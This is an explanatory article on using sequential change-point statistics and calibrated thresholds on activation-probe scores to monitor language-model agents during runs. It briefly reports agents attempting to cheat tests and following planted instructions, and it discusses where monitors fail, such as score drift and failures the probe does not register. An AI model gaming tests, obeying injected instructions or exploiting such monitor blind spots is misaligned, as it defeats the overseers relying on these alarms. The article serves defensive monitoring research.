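# Sequential change-point detection for monitoring a language model's internal states at runtime

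## Background: what is monitored and what an alarm must do

Sequential change-point detection is the branch of statistics for data that arrive one item at a time and whose behavior may change at an unknown time. After each new item, a detection rule determines whether to declare a change or keep monitoring. Requiring more evidence before declaring a change reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) describes the aim as the quickest detection possible within a tolerable risk of false alarm, and traces the field to Walter Shewhart's control charts for factory inspection and Abraham Wald's sequential analysis of the 1940s. Engineers now apply these methods to power networks, internet traffic, seismic sensors and epidemics.

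As a large language model reads and writes text, it produces a sequence of internal states, which are long lists of numbers that whoever runs the model can record. If something goes wrong partway through a long task, these numbers may change. An alarm based on them would have to come soon enough to be useful and rarely enough that people still respond to it.

### How an agent run unfolds

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. A run is one execution of a task by an agent, from the first prompt to the last action. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces them one at a time, each depending on everything before it. Some of what it writes is commands to tools, such as to open a file or run tests. Ordinary software executes each command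 and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model then continues writing.

A step is one action and the result that comes back. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) write a run as a sequence o₀, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, where o₀ is the prompt, each a is an action and each o after o₀ is the observation that follows an action. The number of steps is random, so at step 40 nobody knows whether the run will end at step 50 or step 5,000. This makes false alarms harder to control, because the alarm can misfire at every step.

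Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, typically works for about 45 seconds before stopping, though by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% of these stretches exceeded 45 minutes. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer runs, giving agents 20 large software projects with time limits of two to ten hours. The median run took 2,347 steps, and the average run used 27.2 million tokens. Most of those tokens are repeats, because the software sends the accumulated text back to the model at every call. The models wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens, or roughly 148,000 per run (192.7 million over 1,300 runs). A monitor that scores only the model's own tokens would still make about 148,000 decisions in an average run.

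An agent can start to go wrong partway through a run. In 13.8% of the SWE-Marathon runs the agent made at least one move towards cheating the tests, and one agent issued the same tool call 877 times in a row. A reader of the log can point to where an attempt to cheat begins, but it is harder to say when a slow slide into repetition started. A run can also go wrong when the agent opens a file or web page that contains planted instructions and the model starts to follow them.

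### From activations to scores

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector, often several thousand numbers long, called the activation for that token at that layer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) train a probe on activations from one fixed layer near the middle of the model. A probe is a small classifier that estimates whether some property is present, in their case whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack.

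The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation x by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, giving z = w·x + b. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then turns z into a score between 0 and 1. For example, if the activation had three numbers instead of thousands, an activation of (2, −1, 0.5), weights of (0.5, 1, 2) and a constant of −0.5 would give z = 0.5 and a score of about 0.62. To find the weights and constant, the researcher runs labelled examples through the language model, records the activations, and adjusts w and b to make the scores match the labels as closely as possible, leaving the language model unchanged.

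Kramár and colleagues' linear probe averages w·x over all the tokens of a prompt to classify the prompt as a whole. A monitor that must act during a run needs a separate score for each token or step. As an intermediate option, Kramár and colleagues also test a moving average in which the newest token counts for half and all earlier tokens together count for the other half, and they take its highest value.

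Probes add little computation because they read activations the model already computes. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) measured the slowdown from copying out one layer's activations in a seven-billion-parameter model. Excluding the probe itself, the slowdown was too small to resolve with one request at a time and 0.067% with eight at once. Kramár and colleagues' best probes did about as well as prompting a full language model to judge the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has since put such probes into Gemini. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends using probes first and passing suspicious cases to a slower, more expensive check.

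These methods require access to the model's internals. For operators without the weights, *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies change detection to agent telemetry, the external record of an agent's behaviour. It acknowledges that activations work better when the weights are available.

### The detection problem

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the standard set-up. The scores X₁, X₂, X₃, … follow one probability distribution, the pre-change law f₀, until an unknown time called the change point. From then on they follow another, the post-change law f₁. If nothing ever goes wrong, the change point is infinite. The basic version also assumes that the scores are independent of each other, which is a strong assumption for consecutive tokens in one text.

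The monitor may use only the observations made so far. Statisticians express this by requiring the alarm to be a stopping time, meaning that the decision to stop at observation n depends only on X₁ to Xₙ. Raising an alarm at the first score above 0.9 meets this requirement, but raising one at the highest score of the run does not, because nobody can identify the highest score until the run is over.

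Offline change detection takes the complete sequence and looks for the point that best divides it into a before and an after. Because it can compare data from both sides, it usually locates the change more accurately than sequential detection, and it suits an investigation into what happened. But it runs only after the sequence is complete, which is too late to stop an agent from deleting a database.

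The average run length of an online rule is the mean number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate per observation. "Run" here means a stretch of observations, not an agent's run. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) studies how fast a monitor can detect that a model has begun to make things up. It uses an average run length of 100 tokens as its reference point, which is a false-alarm rate of 1% per token. The passages in that study are about 120 tokens long, so this rate gives roughly one false alarm per passage. Over the 148,000 tokens of an average SWE-Marathon run, it would give nearly 1,500, so it matters whether false alarms are counted per token or per agent run.

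Detection delay is the number of observations between the change point and the alarm. The average delay depends on when the change occurs and on the scores before it, so theorists often use a worst case. Gary Lorden's criterion takes the change time and the earlier scores that make the average delay longest. Moshe Pollak's milder criterion also takes the worst change time but averages over the earlier scores.

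A run can end before the alarm comes, which the classical theory does not account for. Itkin therefore reports delay in two ways, once over only the failures that the monitor caught and once over all failures, counting each miss as a delay of all the remaining tokens. The first figure can look excellent even if the monitor catches very few failures. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) instead defines delay as the fraction of the whole sequence that has passed at the alarm, regardless of when the trouble began. Because of these different definitions, delays from different papers are often not comparable.

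Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between detecting a change quickly and avoiding false alarms with simulated data whose average shifts from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500. The noise is ten times as large as this shift, and the change isn't visible in a plot. A rule that accumulates evidence raises an alarm 60 observations after the change when its threshold is 2. With a threshold of 1, the rule would react sooner, but it also raises a false alarm at observation 112 on the same data.

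### How much evidence one observation carries

The usual measure of evidence for a change is the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of an observation's probability under the post-change distribution divided by its probability under the pre-change distribution. Suppose a coin is fair until some unknown flip, after which it lands heads 80% of the time. A head is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as probable after the change as before it, so its log-likelihood ratio is ln 1.6 = 0.47, which counts as evidence for the change. A tail is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as probable, so its log-likelihood ratio is ln 0.4 = −0.92, which is stronger evidence against the change.

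While the coin is still fair, heads and tails are equally likely, so the log-likelihood ratio averages 0.5 × 0.47 − 0.5 × 0.92, or about −0.22, per flip. After the change, the average is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about +0.19. A running total of the ratios therefore tends to fall before the change and rise after it, and CUSUM, the best-known detection rule, detects that turn.

The average after the change is the KL divergence between the two distributions, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It measures how fast evidence accumulates. For the flips to be 100 times as probable under the biased coin as under the fair one, the evidence must reach ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, which takes about 24 flips on average at 0.19 nats per flip. If the coin changes only to 60% heads, the divergence drops to 0.02 nats and the average wait grows to about 229 flips. Likewise, if a probe's scores barely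 shift when the trouble starts, any rule that keeps false alarms rare will be slow to detect it.

In the coin example, the distributions before and after the change are known exactly, but for a probe's scores they have to be estimated. Much of the disagreement over how to build the alarm is about whether this is feasible for an agent on an unfamiliar task.

### Why AUC does not measure reaction time

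Researchers usually grade probes by AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. Gao equivalently defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Two hypothetical monitors, Early and Late, score the tokens in a set of failing runs. Each run has 20 tokens after the onset of the failure, called bad tokens here, and the tokens before it are called good. Both monitors give every good token a score of 0.2. They give ten of the bad tokens a score of 0.9 and the other ten 0.2, but Early gives the high scores to the first ten and Late to the last ten. A random bad token outscores a random good one half the time and ties with it the other half, so both monitors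 have an AUC of 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, neither raises a false alarm. But Early alarms on the first bad token, a delay of zero, and Late alarms on the eleventh, a delay of ten tokens. If the agent sends a destructive command at the sixth bad token, Late cannot help prevent it, because its alarm comes five tokens afterward.

The two AUCs are equal because the calculation pools all the tokens and ignores their order. Real scores can be just as uneven. Itkin cites work by Snel and colleagues in which the first token of a hallucinated passage was detectable with an AUC near 0.8 and the later ones with an AUC near 0.5, little better than chance. A single AUC for all tokens would hide this difference, which determines the detection delay.

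A monitor's AUC also doesn't determine its detection rate at a given false-alarm limit. Gao tested a probe that predicted whether an agent would carry out planted instructions it had just read. The probe had an AUC of 0.92, but with the threshold set to allow false alarms in at most 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried them out. The comparison is harsh because the AUC ranks single attempts, while each case contains up to ten. Other monitors in the study did much better. One that combined activations with text features to recognise high-stakes requests had an AUC of 0.96 and a detection rate of 64% at the same false-alarm limit.

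### Three ways to build the alarm

Yao Xie, in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), and Itkin both treat the onset of trouble as a change point and detect it with statistics that accumulate evidence across observations. Schirmer and colleagues prefer to use a good score with one fixed threshold, set on held-out examples, and raise an alarm the first time the score crosses it. Sadhuka and colleagues test after every step whether the run still looks like a successful one, using a running measure of evidence whose false-alarm guarantee holds for runs of any length.

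None of the four groups bases its argument on activations. Xie would start from the visible record of interactions and add internal states as an optional refinement. Itkin's monitor reads text features and token probabilities, and the other two groups work mainly with scores from a separate model that checks the output. How well their arguments apply to internal states depends on five questions. Does accumulating evidence over time help more than improving the score would? When nothing is wrong, do a model's internal states stay stable, or do they drift as the context fills up? Can anyone know in advance what is normal for a task the agent has not met before? What counts as one false alarm, and how many held-out runs does it take to certify a false-alarm rate? Do internal states provide earlier warning than the text and tool calls that an outsider can already read?

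## The case for treating the onset of failure as a change point

Xie points out that after a language model is released, users learn to phrase their requests differently, new documents enter the collections it searches, and the developer updates the model. The operator then needs to know whether the system has begun to behave differently, which they cannot tell from any single answer. Xie proposes scoring every completed interaction, for example for reliability or safety, and raising an alarm as soon as a statistic computed from all the scores so far exceeds a threshold. The alarm might lead to a human review, a switch to a fallback system or the suspension of a feature.

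Xie prefers the observable history of prompts, responses and feedback to internal states because auditors can inspect it, whereas internal representations differ between models and many operators can't access them. The article is a position paper with no experiments, and the changes it considers occur across many interactions. Looking for a change in activations within one run therefore extends Xie's proposal. Itkin does place the change point within a single generated passage, but not in activations.

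The mathematics applies whatever the source of the scores, so they can be a probe's output at each token. The argument for a change-point rule is that a failure often continues once it begins. Each later token then provides a little evidence of the failure. That evidence may be too weak to justify an alarm by itself, but a rule that adds it up can react even when no single score looks unusual. Statisticians have also worked out which rule detects a change fastest, and how long it takes, under precisely stated assumptions.

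### From Wald's test to Page's rule

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test decides between two hypotheses about a stream of data, for example that a factory lot is good or that it is bad. The tester adds up the log-likelihood ratios as the observations arrive, and stops to declare the lot bad if the total rises above an upper limit or good if it falls below a lower one. For a 1% rate of each kind of error, the limits are about +4.6 and −4.6. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

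Wald's test assumes that all the data come from one of the two hypotheses, and a run that goes wrong partway through breaks this assumption. Suppose a probe's scores, after rescaling, follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 while the agent behaves correctly, and the mean moves to 1 when it starts to misbehave. The log-likelihood ratio of a score x is then x²/2 − (x − 1)²/2, or x − ½. It averages −0.5 per token before the change and +0.5 after it, so the KL divergence is 0.5 nats. After 1,000 tokens of correct behavior, the running total in Wald's test would be near −500, and the agent would have to misbehave for about another 1,000 tokens to bring it back to zero.

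In 1954 E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, suggested restarting Wald's test every time it decides that nothing is wrong, with the lower limit set at zero. *Change Detection Algorithms*, a chapter of Michèle Basseville and Igor Nikiforov's 1993 textbook, derives CUSUM in this way. Starting from S₀ = 0, the rule is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ℓ_t),

where ℓ_t is the log-likelihood ratio of the newest score, and the alarm comes when S_t reaches a threshold h. Healthy data keep pushing the sum down to zero, where it stays until some evidence for a change arrives.

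The ten scores below are invented. The first five are healthy and the trouble starts at token 6.

| Token | Score x | Increment x − ½ | Total without resets | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | +0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | +0.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | −0.8 | −1.3 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.6 | +1.1 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
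| 8 | 1.9 | +1.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 1.2 | +0.7 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 | +1.5 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

At token 2, a fairly high score raises CUSUM to 0.6. Token 3 would lower it to −0.3, so the rule resets it to zero, as it does again at tokens 4 and 5. The sum mostly rises from token 6, and with a threshold of 4 the alarm comes at token 10, a delay of four tokens. Without resets, the total at token 10 is only 3.0, because it still includes the −1.4 accumulated over the healthy tokens.

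CUSUM equals the running total without resets minus the lowest value that total has had so far, counting the zero at the start. At token 10 that is 3.0 − (−1.4) = 4.4. It is also the largest sum of increments over any stretch ending at the current token, so computing it amounts to trying every possible change point and keeping the one that best fits the data. The estimated change point is the first token after the last reset. Here that is token 6, which is correct. A reviewer with thousands of steps to read would know roughly where to begin. But the estimate can be off by a few tokens. If token 5 had scored 0.6 instead of −0.8, the last reset would have come at token 3, and the estimate would have been token 4.

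### What the theory proves

Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, note that Page wanted a rule that was easy to use and performed well, and did not set out to prove it optimal. The proofs came later, and the guarantee on false alarms is the easiest to follow. It uses the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change points where CUSUM keeps only the best one. With Λ_t for the likelihood ratio of the newest score (that is, e to the power ℓ_t) and R₀ = 0, the statistic is

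R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) × Λ_t.

While nothing is wrong, Λ averages exactly 1, because averaging f₁(x)/f₀(x) over scores drawn from f₀ cancels the f₀ and leaves the total probability under f₁, which is 1. R therefore averages n after n tokens. The optional stopping theorem extends this to the moment of the alarm, when the average value of R equals the average number of tokens so far. If the alarm is set to go off when R reaches 10,000, the average run length must be at least 10,000 tokens. CUSUM with the corresponding threshold, ln 10,000 = 9.2, alarms no sooner, because the largest term of a sum of positive numbers cannot exceed the sum, so its average run length is also at least 10,000 tokens.

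The protection against false alarms holds for any assumed post-change distribution, as long as the pre-change distribution is correct. If an engineer guesses wrongly how the agent will fail, the error only slows detection.

The delay follows from Wald's identity, by which the average sum at stopping equals the average increment times the average number of observations. After the change, CUSUM rises by 0.5 nats per token on average, so it needs about 18 tokens (9.2/0.5) to reach the threshold from zero. Zero is the worst starting point, because CUSUM cannot fall below it however long the agent has behaved well.

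Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, showed that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal. When the average run length γ is large, any rule's worst-case delay is at least about ln γ divided by the KL divergence, and CUSUM attains this bound. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, removed the restriction to large γ. If the observations are independent and both distributions are known, no rule with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. This applies even to a neural network that reads the same scores, but not to one that reads the full activation, from which a better probe might extract more divergence per token.

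The figure of 10,000 is conservative because the sum usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. A standard correction treats the threshold as 1.17 higher than it is. If b is the corrected threshold, the average run length in this example is about 2(e^b − b − 1), or roughly 64,000 tokens, and the delay is just under 19. Lowering the threshold to about 7.35 would bring the actual average run length to 10,000 and shorten the delay to 15 tokens.

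A simpler rule, with no memory of earlier scores, raises an alarm whenever a single score exceeds a cutoff. To keep the average run length at 10,000 tokens, the cutoff has to be 3.72, which a healthy score exceeds once in 10,000 tokens. After the change, a score exceeds it only 0.33% of the time, so the average delay is about 305 tokens, compared with 15 for CUSUM. The gap widens as the limit on false alarms tightens. An operator whose runs contain 148,000 model-written tokens, the average in SWE-Marathon, might accept one false alarm in ten runs, which requires an average run length of about 1.5 million tokens. CUSUM's threshold then rises to 14.2 and its delay to about 28 tokens, while the single-score rule's delay rises to more than 15,000.

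These numbers hold for a shift of one standard deviation. If the mean shifted by four standard deviations, both rules would react within about two tokens. Gong, Lee and colleagues (2022) likewise write in *Neural network-based CUSUM for online change-point detection* that rules without memory can do well on large changes, while CUSUM is sensitive to small ones. Xie and colleagues add that a threshold on the current likelihood ratio is optimal for a different goal, maximizing the chance of detecting a change at the observation where it occurs. The case for CUSUM is therefore strongest when single tokens are ambiguous and a delay of tens of tokens is acceptable.

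### Other ways to define the best rule

*Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) interprets Lorden's worst-case criterion as suited to a change whose timing may depend on what the monitor has already observed, and Pollak's milder criterion as suited to a change that occurs independently of those observations. An agent's failures often depend on its own history. For example, it may start cheating after several failed attempts at a test, and those attempts may already have affected the monitor's scores. Lorden's criterion fits that kind of failure better.

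Under Pollak's criterion, the Shiryaev-Roberts rule and its variants come very close to the minimum delay. For some versions, which start R at a chosen positive value or a random one, the excess delay shrinks to zero as the average run length grows. In the ten-token example, R passes e⁴ = 54.6 at token 9, one token before CUSUM passes the equivalent threshold of 4. This comparison overstates the rule's advantage, because at equivalent thresholds it also raises more false alarms than CUSUM.

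The general problem of finding the exact optimum under Pollak's criterion for a finite average run length was open until 2026. In *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, Tajer (2026) describes each rule by the probability that it is still running after a series of observations. For every candidate delay, Tajer finds the largest average run length that any rule can achieve. The optimum is the smallest delay for which this run length reaches the required value. Rules arbitrarily close to the optimum update a statistic much like R, but the amount added at each step and the alarm threshold may vary over time. For one model with two possible outcomes per observation, Tajer proves that no Shiryaev-Roberts rule with a constant threshold is optimal, even with the best starting value. Any gain over simpler rules is small once false alarms are rare, because CUSUM also approaches the lower bound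 under Pollak's criterion.

Albert Shiryaev took a Bayesian approach in 1963. He assumed that the change has the same small probability ρ of occurring at each step if it has not already occurred, and the monitor computes the probability that it has happened by now. The solution, as Karunamuni and Zhang summarise it in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, is to stop as soon as this probability exceeds a fixed level. Among all rules with the same chance of a false alarm, Shiryaev's has the shortest average delay.

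If p is the current probability that a change has occurred, it rises to q = p + (1 − p)ρ before the next score arrives, to allow for a change at this step. After the score arrives, the probability becomes qΛ/(qΛ + 1 − q). In the annotated passages that Itkin used, 0.4% of faithful tokens were followed immediately by a hallucinated one. With ρ = 0.004, the ten scores in the table give a probability of about 20% after token 9 and only 53% after token 10, where CUSUM passes its threshold of 4. An operator may find a probability easier to act on than a sum of 4.4 nats, but its accuracy depends on the assumed ρ.

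A constant ρ also describes some failures poorly. For example, planted instructions can reach an agent only when it reads something. *Sequential change detection revisited* suggests that a rule might improve on CUSUM if it used more accurate knowledge of when a change can occur, and a log of tool calls would supply some of that knowledge.

### When tokens depend on each other

These exact results all assume independent observations, but consecutive tokens are dependent. In an extreme case where every score appears twice, CUSUM would count each piece of evidence twice. In the normal example with a threshold of 9.2, its average run length would then fall from about 64,000 tokens to about 1,250.

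Lai (1998) extended the theory to dependent data in *Information bounds and quick detection of parameter changes in stochastic systems*. The generalised rule replaces each log-likelihood ratio with a conditional one, which compares how probable the new score is under the two regimes given all the scores before it. If a score is repeated, the ratio for the second copy is zero because it is fully predictable from the first under both regimes, so it is not counted twice. According to Xie and colleagues, the result requires the average of the conditional ratios after the change to converge quickly enough to some positive value I, whenever the change occurs. The shortest possible delay is then about (ln γ)/I for a large average run length γ, and the generalised CUSUM attains it.

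Xie relies on this version and describes the relevant event in a language-model system as a change in the distribution of the score given the past. This removes the objection that token scores are not independent, but the engineer has to know how each score depends on everything before it, both in normal operation and during a failure. Learning this takes much more data than learning two fixed distributions. Lai's result also holds only in the limit of rare false alarms, so it does not guarantee how a particular threshold will perform on a particular model.

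### Failures of the wrong size

The actual shift may not be the 1 that the rule was built for. With the threshold at 9.2 and the correction for overshoot, a shift of 2 takes about 7 tokens to detect and a shift of 0.75 takes about 34. At a shift of 0.5 the increments average zero, so the sum reaches the threshold only through random fluctuation, after about 108 tokens. A shift of 0.25 takes about 1,400 tokens because the sum still tends to fall after the change.

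The usual remedy is to consider many possible shifts. The generalised likelihood ratio version of CUSUM finds the change point and shift size that best fit the data. In general it cannot be computed from a single stored number, so practical versions search only a limited window of recent data. The mixture method instead takes a weighted average over the possible shifts. An approximation that needs little computation is to run four CUSUMs side by side, for shifts of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, and trigger an alarm when any of them crosses its threshold. Raising each threshold by ln 4, or about 1.4, preserves the guaranteed average run length. This adds about three tokens to the delay for a shift of 1, but cuts the delay for a shift of 0.25 from 1,400 tokens to a little over 300.

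This works when failures shift the score by different amounts. It cannot help with a failure that doesn't change the score, such as when an agent starts leaking data but the probe was trained to recognise cheating.

### Turning a probe's output into evidence

CUSUM needs log-likelihood ratios, and a probe is a classifier. Bayes' theorem connects the two. If a probe gives the true probability that a token with activation x is a bad one, then

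log-odds of "bad" = log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) + log(share of bad tokens in training / share of good tokens).

Subtracting the last term, the prior log-odds of the training data, gives the log-likelihood ratio. A linear probe already computes the log-odds as z = w·x + b, the input to the sigmoid, so no new model is needed.

Gong and colleagues prove the corresponding fact about training with the logistic loss, the standard loss for such classifiers. With equal numbers of good and bad examples, the expected loss from an output φ at a point x is proportional to f₀(x) log(1 + e^φ) + f₁(x) log(1 + e^(−φ)). Its derivative is (f₀e^φ − f₁)/(1 + e^φ), which is zero only when e^φ = f₁/f₀. The output that minimizes the expected loss is therefore the log-likelihood ratio, log(f₁/f₀). In the normal example, a well-trained probe on the single number x would learn a weight of 1 and a constant of −½, so its output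 would be x − ½, the CUSUM increment.

The correction for the training shares can be large. A token with z = 0.5 gets a score of 0.62 from the sigmoid. If half the training tokens were bad, the evidence for a change is 0.5 nats. If only 10% were bad, the prior log-odds are ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.2, and the same score gives 2.7 nats of evidence, because the probability has risen from 10% to 62%. Without the correction, every increment in the 10% case would be 2.2 nats too low. In the normal example, the increments would then average −1.7 even after the change, and CUSUM would almost never raise the alarm.

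Real probes have limited training data and imperfect calibration, so their log-odds only approximate the log-likelihood ratio. Itkin gives a formula for the resulting detection delay. Let Y be the increment the monitor uses, with a negative average before the change and a positive average after it, and let ω be the positive number for which e^(ωY) averages 1 on healthy tokens. The score's information rate is ω times the average of Y after the change, and the delay for an average run length of γ is about ln γ divided by this rate. The rate cannot exceed the KL divergence, and it equals the divergence only if the score is a rescaled and shifted version of the true log-likelihood ratio.

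A probe whose log-odds are all twice too large works just as well if the engineer doubles the threshold. An error in the constant subtracted from each score, however, can delay detection. If the increment in the normal example were x − 0.2 instead of x − 0.5, the information rate would fall from 0.5 to 0.32 nats, and the delay for an average run length of 10,000 would grow from 18 tokens to 29. Itkin sets the constant midway between the average log-odds of good and bad tokens, which gives 0.5 in this example. The formula assumes independent scores and a high threshold, so it is better for comparing probes than for predicting an exact delay.

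Rare scores are a harder problem. *Training Neural Networks for Likelihood/Density Ratio Estimation* (2019) compared exact CUSUM with versions that learned the log-likelihood ratio from 500 or 2,500 examples of each class. When the monitored stream is much longer than the training set, values too rare to have appeared in training occur repeatedly and cause wrong updates, especially when the required time between false alarms is long. A run of 148,000 tokens will produce many activations unlike any in a training set of a few thousand.

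Learned likelihood ratios have worked on other data. *DeepLLR-CUSUM* trained a small neural network to estimate log-likelihood ratios from hourly computer-network measurements and from synthetic streams, then fed the estimates into CUSUM. It set the threshold by resampling blocks of consecutive observations, which preserves the dependence between neighbours. The average delay was 1.2 to 1.3 observations, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 for a CUSUM that assumed normal distributions and 28 to 55 for one based on a forecasting network's errors. The small improvement over the CUSUM that assumed normal distributions suggests that the changes were easy to detect, so the result is weak evidence about faint shifts in a probe's scores.

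Gong and colleagues' own method does not need examples of failure. During monitoring, it trains a network to distinguish recent data from a stock of normal data. If nothing has changed, the two are indistinguishable, and the network's average output on held-out data is the same for both. After a change, the averages differ, and the method adds their difference, minus a small constant, to the CUSUM statistic. The constant keeps the statistic from rising when nothing has changed. For an agent, the normal data would be activations from healthy runs, and the recent data would be activations from the last few hundred tokens. Such a monitor could catch unforeseen kinds of failure. However, it would also react to any other difference from the normal data, such as a switch from writing code to writing documentation. It also has to train a network throughout the run.

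### The full procedure

For a probe trained in advance, the steps from activation to alarm are these:

1. Collect complete runs, some healthy and some failing, and mark the token at which each failure begins. Set aside part of the healthy runs as a calibration set.
2. Choose a layer and record its activation for every token the model writes.
3. Train a probe with the logistic loss to separate tokens after the onset from healthy ones. Note the share of each class in the training data.
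4. On the calibration set, compute each token's increment ℓ, which is the probe's log-odds minus the prior log-odds. Check that e^ℓ averages no more than 1. If it averages more, subtract the logarithm of that average from every increment.
5. Choose the average run length γ, start with a threshold of h = ln γ, and adjust it by running the monitor over the calibration set.
6. During a live run, update S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ℓ_t) at each token and store the position of the last reset.
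7. When S_t reaches h, pause the agent and pass the run to a slower check, together with the estimated onset.

After the probe produces its output, the monitor needs only one addition and one comparison per token, and it stores only the current sum and one position. Xie and colleagues explain that the time to a false alarm is roughly exponentially distributed, so the operator can convert an average run length into the probability of a false alarm per run. A healthy run of 148,000 tokens has about a 9% chance of a false alarm when γ is 1.5 million tokens, and a false alarm is practically certain when γ is 10,000.

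The most demanding assumption is that healthy scores follow a known distribution that stays the same within a run and across tasks, or at least depends on earlier scores in a known way. In the normal example, if the mean of the healthy scores rose by a quarter of a standard deviation, the average run length before a false alarm at a threshold of 9.2 would drop from 64,000 tokens to about 1,400. The failing runs used for training must also resemble future failures. If they do not, the alarm comes late, or never if the score does not move, but false alarms do not become more frequent.

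The procedure also assumes that the change is abrupt and lasts. When a model slides slowly into repetition, the evidence builds up gradually. Other failures end before the monitor can detect them. The hallucinated passages in Itkin's data lasted about 11 tokens on average, so a monitor that needs 18 tokens to detect a change would miss most of them, however well it performed in theory. An 18-token delay does less harm when an agent has adopted a wrong plan and will follow it for hundreds of steps.

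## The case for one calibrated threshold on a good score

Using CUSUM requires knowing how much evidence each score provides, and a failure has to last long enough for that evidence to build up. Schirmer and colleagues test a monitor that has neither requirement. After each step, a separate model called a verifier estimates the probability that the output so far is safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this score falls below a fixed threshold. They find that this rule is competitive with more elaborate ones, and that the quality of the score limits how well any monitor can perform.

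If s_k is the score at step k and λ is the threshold, the alarm comes at the first step where

s_k < λ.

If a probe estimates trouble instead of safety, the sign is reversed. A step may be a token, a line of reasoning or a whole reply. The rule does not use earlier scores, and λ stays the same throughout the run.

### Setting the threshold

Whether a run triggers an alarm depends only on its lowest score. To set the threshold λ, the developer records the lowest score of each safe run in a calibration set and picks a value that few of these minima fall below. Each run contributes one number, so the developer doesn't need to know how the scores within a run depend on each other or what distribution they follow, whereas CUSUM's exact guarantees require knowing both.

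The false-alarm risk R(λ) is the probability that a safe run has a score below λ at any step. If the developer simply chose the λ at which 5% of the calibration runs trigger an alarm, the risk for new runs would be slightly higher, because the threshold was fitted to those particular runs. Conformal risk control, a method developed by Angelopoulos and colleagues, corrects for this. Let n be the number of safe calibration runs, R̂(λ) the share of them that trigger an alarm, and ε the risk the operator will tolerate. The developer takes the largest λ for which

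n/(n + 1) × R̂(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

This amounts to adding one imaginary safe run that triggers an alarm. With 99 safe runs and ε = 5%, at most four may trigger an alarm, since (4 + 1)/100 = 5%, so λ is the fifth-lowest minimum. If a new safe run comes from the same source as the 99, its minimum is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it lands among the lowest five and triggers an alarm 5% of the time. According to *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026), the method can control the average of any bounded loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes.

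The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 99 runs, the true risk is above 5% for about 44% of those sets. Schirmer and colleagues therefore also test a stricter version, based on work by Bates and colleagues. It computes an upper confidence bound U(λ, n, δ), which the true risk exceeds with probability at most δ, and takes the largest λ for which U(λ, n, δ) ≤ ε. With δ = 5%, the bound they use allows no alarms on the 99 runs. The lower threshold misses more failures, so they suggest this version when a single violation would be serious and calibration data are plentiful.

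The developer can instead limit missed failures by applying the same procedure to failing runs and choosing the smallest threshold that keeps misses within the limit. Schirmer and colleagues know of no other language model monitor with such a guarantee. But a single threshold can guarantee a limit on either misses or false alarms, not both, and false alarms became frequent when they kept misses low.

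All these guarantees require new runs to resemble the calibration runs, and they hold only on average across runs of different lengths. Suppose half of an operator's runs have 10,000 tokens and half have 148,000, and every safe token has the same independent chance of triggering an alarm. A threshold with an average false-alarm risk of 5% would interrupt about 0.7% of the short runs and 9.3% of the long ones.

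This procedure also works for rules that accumulate evidence. A developer could record the highest value that CUSUM reaches in each safe run and calibrate its threshold in the same way. The reasons for calibrating on whole runs therefore don't count against accumulating evidence, and only experiments can settle whether a detector should do so.

### How the simple rule performed

Schirmer and colleagues compared the two versions of their threshold with two versions of the monitor by Sadhuka and colleagues. That monitor combines the history of scores into a running measure of evidence that the run is failing. Its "anytime" version uses an alarm level derived from theory, and its "PAC" version uses one calibrated on held-out successful runs. All four monitors used the same scores.

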